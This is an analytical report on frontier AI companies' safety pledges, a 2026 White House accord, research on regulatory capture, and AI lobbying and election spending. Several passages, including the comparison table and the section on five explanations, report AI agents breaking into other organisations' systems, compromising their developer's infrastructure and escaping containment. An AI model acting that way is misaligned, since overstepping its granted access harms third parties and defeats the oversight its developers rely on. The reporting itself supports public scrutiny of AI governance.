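Six companies signed the voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promise four layers of protection: internal controls on dangerous abilities and unintended access to other systems, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by the board.

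At first the accord had no timetable for any of this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some dates that the government and the companies agreed on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance by that date.

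Nobody audits the accord as a whole. Each company picks and hires its own auditor and faces no penalty if it doesn't, although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The accord requires more outside checking than the early Responsible Care code for chemical companies did, but its auditors have no equivalent of the regulator that backed the nuclear industry's inspectors and could shut down a plant.

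Money could also weaken the auditors, because an auditor who depends on six customers can't easily risk offending one of them. In a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay the evaluators and how they would support themselves.

### How the retreats and the restraint differ

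| Change | Reason the company gave | Place of competition in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes the Superalignment team, May 2024 | Integrating the work into its research | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause, April 2025 | A rival's release can change the risks | Triggers the clause |
| OpenAI closes the Mission Alignment team, February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Not mentioned |
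| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February 2026 | A lone pause could leave careless developers in front | Central |
| OpenAI pauses training, summer 2026 | Securing tests after the break-in, and Astra's hacking ability | A cost of delay, without naming rivals |
| OpenAI pauses training, September 2026 | Containing another escape | A cost that OpenAI later acknowledged |
| Anthropic delays training, November 2026 | Meeting a higher standard before training starts | A cost, measured against a lead of a few months |

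Companies cited competition in both groups of cases, but in different ways. In 2025 and February 2026 they gave it as a reason for making fewer promises. After July they said they had accepted a competitive disadvantage. On 1 December RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported a new appeal from OpenAI for shared safety thresholds, so that cautious companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. OpenAI added that it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors.

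The cutbacks mostly changed standing rules and teams, while much of the tightening was temporary. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, and neither stopped all its work. The new monitoring and isolation are more durable, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have restored what it gave up earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a policy framework on the pace of development by that date. Both documents will show whether the companies are willing to bind themselves again in writing.

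### Five explanations for the change

**The damage from the incidents** fits the dates best as an explanation. Both companies paused work soon after their agents had broken into other people's systems, and OpenAI did so again after its September escape. The incidents also made the danger less of an externality. California alleges that OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own infrastructure as well as other people's, which a developer would obviously want to prevent. But incidents don't explain everything. Amodei insists that none prompted the November delay. Meta's models also had an incident, which ITPro links to errors by an outside testing firm, but Zuckerberg still saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown.

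**Fear of regulators** explains the later steps better than the earlier ones. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates the state's formal investigation and first subpoena to September, after OpenAI had announced its summer pause. OpenAI revealed its four evaluators on the day California sued, but the lawsuit can't have caused the programme, because Transluce's own announcement is dated three days earlier and OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts. The investigation may have sped it up.

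Fear of a lawsuit can also make a company less open. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The companies had less to fear from Washington, since President Trump praised their "self-policing".

**Planned share offerings** could push a company either way. Reuters noted in October that federal requirements might hurt profits by slowing new releases, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company about to sell shares wants to show growth, but it also wants to avoid a disaster in the weeks before the sale. Anthropic listed on 19 November and announced its training delay 11 days later, so it was still cautious after investors had bought in. Meta also delayed Muse, even though it had been a public company for years.

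Anthropic's shares were up 8% after it announced the delay, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported a jump. For a company worth around $1.3 trillion, an 8% rise adds roughly $100 billion. This weakens the claim that the stock market makes any pause impossible, though one day's trading can have many causes and nobody knows how investors would react to a six-month delay.

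**Staff pressure** was visible at both companies. The title of Amodei's September essay closely resembles the title of *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July letter. He wrote the essay after researchers had left Anthropic and issued public warnings. Amodei also describes a gentler pressure, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters.

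This explanation fits OpenAI less well. In October it fired three employees who worked on safety. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. A company that feared losing its safety staff would presumably have handled this more gently, unless the breach was serious. The 2023 crisis showed that staff can also use their power against the directors who are supposed to restrain the company.

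**Sincere concern** is the hardest explanation to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he worked on AI risks as early as 2016, before Anthropic existed, and that the size of those risks depends on developers' choices. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The November delay supports him because it came without a new incident or a rival's agreement. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February also supports him. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

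Sincerity also doesn't predict what a company will do. Somebody who truly believes that careful developers must stay at the front could drop a pause pledge in February and delay a model in November after seeing agents escape. Mowshowitz objects to the belief itself. He thinks Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race as well as into better safety practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate.

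I think the incidents best explain when the companies acted, and concern or staff pressure best explains why Anthropic did more than it had to.

A few cases aren't enough to tell the five explanations apart, because all five pressures grew at the same time. The incidents, which happened just as both companies were preparing to sell shares, brought in the regulators and alarmed the staff. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't independent cases either, since Altman copied Amodei's pledge. An investigator would learn more from a company that had a serious incident but no share sale, or one whose staff protested before anything had gone wrong.

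The lawsuit in California may produce better evidence than any of the companies' statements. If it goes ahead, the state can demand internal messages from the weeks before and after the break-in, which could show what worried OpenAI's managers when they stopped training. Litigation made the tobacco companies' internal files public in the same way, but a settlement could keep OpenAI's private.

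## Studies of how the industry influences AI policy

Companies also resist or support safety changes by influencing what governments require. Officials often need the companies' help, because few officials have built an AI model and the developers hold most of the information about what their models can do. When a lobbyist meets with officials and explains that a proposed test doesn't work, this may improve the bill or weaken it, and an outsider who knows only that they met can't tell which.

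### Two opposite forms of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He wrote that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In this theory, established companies want strict rules because a requirement such as an expensive licence is only a nuisance to them but may keep small rivals out of the market.

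Later researchers described a form of regulatory capture opposite to Stigler's, in which companies use their influence to get weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all. Legislators who worry about Stigler's form should distrust a strict bill that the largest companies support, while those who worry about the opposite form should distrust a weak bill or a voluntary code that replaces a bill.

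*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, it isn't capture when legislators write a bad law without any help from companies, or when a company talks them out of a useless rule.

Harm to the public interest is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. If a company persuades a legislature to delete a requirement for outside testing before every release, someone who cares most about accidents may call this capture, while someone who cares most about innovation may call it a sensible amendment. Even if they agreed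 on the goal, they would need to know how many accidents the tests would have prevented to judge whether deleting the requirement harmed the public.

A real case from the interviews is just as ambiguous. Companies help fund some government posts for technical experts. A former congressional staffer said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies may be paying for regulatory restraint, or people who understand the technology may be better at recognising a bad rule.

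### What policy experts observed

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, foundations and advocacy groups, mostly in the US. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

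| Way of influencing policy | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or other ties that shape the research policymakers rely on | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only what helps the company | 9 |
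| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical expertise or famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Political contributions and favours | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

A company that sets the policy agenda may never need to contest the wording of a bill. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would cost the US its race with China, or that they had to choose between safety and innovation. Some worried that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The scorecards treat the same documents as promises worth keeping. Both views could be right, since a legislator can conclude from a useful promise that no law is necessary.

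Companies can also steer a debate toward technical details, where they have the advantage. The former congressional staffer compared arguing with a company about such details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials need some technical details to write a workable law, but groups without engineers can't easily take part in a purely technical discussion.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, and rules that put duties on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the French AI company Mistral. Two interviewees independently described how he then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements.

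Most of the experts nevertheless did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against that conclusion. The US then had no rules in force specific to general-purpose AI, which could mean either that the government was still deciding what to do or that companies had persuaded it to do nothing.

The table counts the interviews in which people treated a method as important. It doesn't measure how often companies use the method or whether it works. The list may have reminded people of methods they wouldn't have brought up themselves. The interviews included nobody from a leading developer to give the companies' side, and they took place before California's SB 53 and the recent growth of political spending on AI.

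### Arguments and alleged lawbreaking in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, bribery, sponsorship of events, retaliation against whistleblowers and complaints of unfair treatment, then searched 100 news articles for them. Abeba Birhane also led the earlier study of values in machine-learning papers, with a different team.

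Of those articles, 75 were Reuters reports from periods around four events: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The researchers took the other 25 from a collection they had built up in a private discussion forum, and used them to test the list.

Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the 27 mechanisms, averaging 3.2 per article in their own collection and 2.3 in the Reuters sample. The gap was much wider for some mechanisms. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in their own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. The combined totals therefore depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

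They also recorded the arguments that people used to justify capture, and found at least one in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Appeals to the national interest came third, and appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12. But some rules may stifle innovation, and counting how often people make this argument doesn't show how often it is false or has misled a legislator.

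Another large group of instances concerned companies that allegedly ignored or misread existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and employment. Under the two-part definition, breaking copyright law doesn't by itself count as capture. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated violations can become normal, which in practice leaves the companies outside the law. One expert in the earlier interviews described how violations could turn into influence over policy. In what the expert called the Uber model, a company disrupts the taxi regulators until they have to legalise what it does. To show that this has happened in AI, a researcher would need a case in which a government changed a law to permit what a company was already doing illegally.

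The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no choices in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. For example, one article reported that Mistral had formed a partnership with a German defence company in an attempt to build ties with the German government. Only one researcher labelled this economic coercion of a government, and the two then decided that only explicit threats count as coercion. The procedure removed some doubtful labels, but another team could easily arrive at a total far from 249.

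Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't connect any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than a count of news reports can support.

### Written comments to federal agencies

Before a US federal agency makes a new rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants gain an advantage through the volume of technical information they submit. She calls this information capture. If AI companies do this, their comments should contain a lot of technical material.

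Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets on AI at ten agencies. A docket is an agency's public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without usable text. They then used language models to find the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments, and checked samples by hand.

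In comments of the same length, universities included 2.4 times as many citations as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Only individuals cited less than businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

Tran and colleagues conclude that little evidence supports the idea that public comments alone give companies an information advantage. Their findings count against the simplest version of information capture, but they have gaps. The main comparison holds length constant, so it would miss a company that overwhelmed an agency by writing longer comments or sending more of them. Citations are also an imperfect measure of technical content, because a developer that describes its own unpublished tests may give the agency valuable information without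 citing anything.

Trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as individual businesses did, and government documents 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies state their position and leave their trade associations to argue it in detail, in the terms that agencies use.

Businesses and other kinds of organisations relied on their own evidence. More than half of the commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

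Agencies can read comments and ignore them. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues conflicts on whether businesses have disproportionate influence. Some early studies found little sign of it, but Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors later found that businesses did have such influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, which Love attributes partly to their wanting a record that will stand up in court. A company's appearance in the official record is therefore poor evidence that it got what it wanted.

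### Why the findings differ

Advocacy came up in 13 of the 17 interviews, but lobbying appeared in only 3% of the Reuters articles. Both figures could be accurate, because congressional staff attend private meetings and reporters rarely do. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, their least popular requests are unlikely to appear in formal comments, which companies write knowing that anyone can read them.

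The interviews match the comments more closely on information. Overload came up in only one interview, while information management, which includes withholding information, came up in nine. A company that withholds evidence would write comments with few sources, as businesses did, but so would a company that merely sees a comment as a place to state its opinion.

None of these researchers measured the effect of influence on a final rule. Many of the dockets that Tran and colleagues studied haven't led to a regulation, so those dockets had no outcome to test. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that even a rule that matches a company's request doesn't prove capture. To prove it, a researcher would have to trace the provision back to the request and show that officials would otherwise have written something else and that the change harmed the public.

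### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Investors and start-ups have accused the leading AI developers of calling for safety rules that only those developers can afford to follow, which would be Stigler's form of capture. Wei and colleagues doubt that some companies' accusations of capture are sincere, and give Andreessen Horowitz as an example. The venture capital firm would profit from lighter rules for its AI start-ups, though its accusations could still be right.

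Some critics who distrust companies' talk about safety expect it to lead to expensive licences, while others expect it to lead to standards that companies set for themselves. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, takes the second view. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, the paper argues that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a developer might say that its own tests already deal with the danger, so a law is unnecessary. Deepak P.'s *AI Safety* (2024) raises the related worry that harmful uses of AI will come to seem normal once they have a "veneer of safety".

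In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He accepts that companies often shape rules to suit themselves, and that this can happen without corruption because officials come to rely on the companies' expertise. He proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

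Ball offers thin support for this, a footnote citing an article that argued Amazon had planned its growth around gaps in existing competition law. One company's use of existing law can't show how often the whole industry has asked for new rules. He worries more that other interest groups, such as lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, might press a central AI regulator to protect them from competition by AI. That would also be capture, but by industries the regulator was never meant to oversee.

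Only three experts in the 2024 interviews discussed whether developers use AI policy to hold back competitors, and two doubted it. One said that developers weren't seeking barriers because they hadn't yet turned their products into a successful business. That argument is out of date now that Anthropic's revenue has grown. The other said that regulatory barriers are irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is a stronger argument. A safety rule that cost each company $20 million a year would equal 2% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so a company that could afford the training could also afford to comply. But the rule would take half the revenue of a start-up that adapts someone else's model and brings in $40 million a year. It would therefore be a serious barrier only if it applied beyond the companies at the frontier.

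A rule can also become a barrier without anybody intending it. Ball points out that many proposals apply to models above a technical threshold. Because AI improves quickly, a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover ordinary ones, including those of small companies that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the leading companies themselves than set a threshold for models.

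The developers of openly downloadable models, which are close behind the frontier, may be the rivals that incumbents could hurt most with a strict rule. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models. A company that runs its models on its own servers could easily follow a law requiring such monitoring for every powerful model, but the law could force open competitors out of the market. Such a law might benefit incumbents and still be justified if open release is dangerous enough.

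One law can combine both forms of capture by requiring too little of the incumbent and perhaps too much of newcomers. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids any new expense while its competitors have to catch up.

Most of the industry seems more likely to want weak rules than strict ones. Most of the experts feared weak rules, and Birhane and colleagues found 11 recurring arguments in news articles, none of them for stricter rules. However, the articles stop in March 2025, and the researchers were looking for arguments that justify capture, which they associate mainly with deregulation. Anthropic's aim is harder to judge, because its support for stricter rules could come from real concern or from a wish to burden rivals.

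### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A company's general support for regulation is weak evidence of its aim, because companies with very different aims can express it. Their positions on particular provisions are likely to differ more.

| If the company mainly wants to ... | Exemption for small companies | Binding duties | Inspectors who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rivals out | Opposes it | Supports those it already meets | Opposes them if they could stop its own releases |
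| Avoid regulation | Has little reason to oppose it | Prefers voluntary standards | Opposes them |
| Reduce the danger | Supports it where small companies pose little risk | Supports them even at extra cost to itself | Accepts them if they are competent |

These are predictions, and a company may have several aims at once. A developer sincerely worried about safety could oppose an exemption for small companies because it thinks their models are dangerous too. Cases are therefore most informative when a company supports a rule that would cost it more than its rivals, or opposes one that would cost it nothing.

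Companies' private requests to policymakers would be better evidence than their public statements. Researchers could compare a company's emails and suggested amendments with its public statements from the same time. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, has obtained such documents. According to a passage that Birhane and colleagues quote, the group concluded that years of pressure from technology companies had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products. That supports the weak-rules explanation in the EU, although the group is not a neutral source.

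Whether safety rules keep competitors out is a separate question from what companies want. Researchers could answer it by recording how much companies of different sizes spend on complying with a law, and how many new companies enter the market before and after it takes effect. California's SB 53 places some of its duties only on large developers, so it could eventually show whether such a law discourages companies from growing. It would be poor evidence of how a law that covers companies of all sizes affects start-ups.

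## Public records of lobbying and election spending

Companies' private requests to legislators rarely become public, but US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying. Every three months, a company with federal lobbyists tells Congress how much it spent, which subjects and bills its lobbyists discussed, and which parts of government they contacted. It doesn't have to disclose which side it took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that a declared expense doesn't prove the company got what it wanted.

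In the third quarter of 2026, for example, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, oversight of AI safety, copyright, and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). A company would lobby only in favor of antitrust protection, which could make cooperation on safety easier. But a company that lobbies on safety oversight may want to strengthen inspections or to avoid them.

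In the European Union's transparency register, organisations estimate their yearly lobbying costs within broad bands and name the laws they want to influence. The bands hide small changes in spending, and here too outsiders usually have to look elsewhere to learn what a company asked for.

### What the developers spend on lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI both spend far more on federal lobbying than they did at the start of 2025.

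| Company | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.36 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $0.56 million | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures from Issue One, a political reform group. The latest figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic began lobbying only in 2023, when it spent $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

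Older technology companies spend much more on lobbying. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, while Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet (Google's parent) $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But these totals also include lobbying on trade, digital taxes, privacy and content moderation, and they don't show how much was spent on AI.

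Among the older companies, Google's spending has hardly changed. It reported about $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Microsoft's spending rose over the same period, from $2 million to $2.69 million. Spending grew fastest at young companies that had little presence in Washington, so some of that growth may be the cost of opening an office there.

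Published totals for the same companies can differ widely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies' own reports add up to only $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a definition from the tax code, while the other two used the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the companies' reported figures.

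A likelier explanation is that POGO also counted reports from outside lobbying firms. A company's own total already includes what it pays those firms, so adding their reports would count some money twice. Nvidia's figures also suggest this. Infobae gives $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026, but Nvidia's own reports can't total more than $5.4 million, because it spent $1.25 million in the second quarter and $2.15 million in the third, and had never spent over $2 million in a quarter before then. POGO's growth rate may still be about right if it used the same method in both years.

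### Whether the threat of rules drives the spending

Lobbying has grown along with the number of proposals to regulate AI. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harm. Anthropic increased its lobbying spending during its dispute with the Pentagon, and OpenAI set its own spending record in the quarter when its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is consistent with companies spending more when rules become more likely, but their revenue and staff were also growing.

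In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says that the industry lobbies as much for government support as against regulation. Anthropic's third-quarter list of lobbying issues includes export controls, children's safety online and a bill to make data centre developers pay for their electricity. Export controls could hurt a Chinese rival, so lobbying for them would be weak evidence of how Anthropic views rules on itself.

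Many other organisations lobby on AI. Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying* reports that 774 organisations, including hospitals, banks and weapons makers, had lobbyists working on AI in 2025, five times as many as in 2020. More than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI that year, according to a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, cited in Moore (2026), *AI Boom on K Street*. Some of these organisations oppose the developers, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

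Lobbying is cheap for the leading AI companies. Anthropic spent $5.68 million on it in the first nine months of 2026, less than 0.02% of its revenue. The industry has spent far more on elections.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one national set of AI rules, began in August 2025. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Other donors include Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway.

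The Brockmans had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after strong objections from OpenAI's staff, according to NDTV Profit. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's political giving at $50 million, which is consistent with that account because the total includes $25 million they gave to a committee that supports President Trump. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in all, mainly to Republicans, and less than half of it went to the group that campaigns specifically on AI.

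Public First, which favours stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic's $40 million went to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. WYSU (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation. The condition may have less effect than it seems to, because using Anthropic's money for research and lobbying could free up other donors' money for campaigns.

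The two networks disagree less than their rivalry suggests. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both favour some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree over whether a federal standard should override state laws, and even on that their positions aren't complete opposites.

Meta set up its own committees to influence state elections. One, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to support AI-friendly candidates across the country, and another is for California (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Tallies of spending on congressional races omit this money, although state legislatures have passed most of the American laws aimed at frontier AI.

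### What election filings leave out

Super PACs must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but many nonprofits don't have to. Outsiders know about Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action because Anthropic announced them. The group's co-founder Brad Carson has said that employees of OpenAI and Google also gave, but public records don't show whether they did. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, can also run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them.

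Even disclosed money can be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing Sledge in The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

Committees also pass money to each other. Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026), but $47 million of this went to other committees, such as its Democratic arm, Think Big, and its Republican arm, American Mission. Adding these transfers to the advertising they paid for counts the same dollars twice.

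For these reasons, published totals for AI election money vary enormously.

| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future said its whole network had raised by April 2026 | Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) |
| $75.98 million | Money received by Leading the Future's main committee by 14 October | Libnanews |
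| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on the primaries | Sledge |

If the two networks' midterm totals are roughly right, the side that wants stricter rules spent more. That would contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for secure AI and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Smaller groups also spent on the stricter side. Tomorrow Together, for example, spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation, according to Riccardi in *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

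The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to the industry's political groups. The center, which campaigns for limits on political spending, treats the donors as one small faction that wants to dominate the debate. The total shows how much access wealthy donors can buy, but much of the money funded two opposing campaigns.

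The tallies of AI money also leave out the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election. Musk controls xAI, but he has many other political interests. Whether his spending belongs in the total depends on his motive, which filings don't record.

### The strategy borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. According to Sledge, Fairshake's method was to build up a huge fund, use it to punish candidates who supported unwelcome regulation, and give money to friends and possible friends in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, used to be Fairshake's spokesman.

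Punishing a few opponents is much cheaper than fighting all of them. Spending $8 million against each of the 435 members of the House of Representatives would cost almost $3.5 billion. Spending it against one candidate might be enough to deter the others if they can't tell who will be next. A large unspent fund helps for the same reason. In July 2026, Leading the Future still had $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

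If election spending scares legislators away from regulating AI, spending records will miss most of the effect, because filings don't show which bills legislators dropped or never wrote out of fear. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argues that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers in this way, according to WIRED, as cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. She may be right about the aim, but the count of at least 99 federal AI bills suggests that Congress isn't very intimidated.

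Fairshake did poorly in the 2026 midterms. The cryptocurrency industry spent $166 million, including $64 million to try to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, but Brown won, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Politicians have somewhat less reason to fear such spending after a well-known target wins despite it.

### The Bores primary in New York

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future named him its first target in November 2025 and set out to stop him winning the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026.

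The published totals for the race differ slightly. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. NDTV Profit and Stan report that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him, for a total of about $23 million. If Leading the Future's $8.1 million is right, Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, so the sources probably differ on how much spending for Bores to count.

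On either count, Bores had more AI money behind him than against him, so his defeat doesn't show that the larger budget wins. He might also have lost without the spending. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a critic of Leading the Future who noticed that the group hadn't celebrated the result and took this as a sign that it knew it wasn't responsible.

Leading the Future also gained little in Congress, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The main benefit would have to be the warning to other legislators, but the race also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules and angered OpenAI's own employees. Brockman then withdrew a donation worth three times what the network had spent against Bores. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

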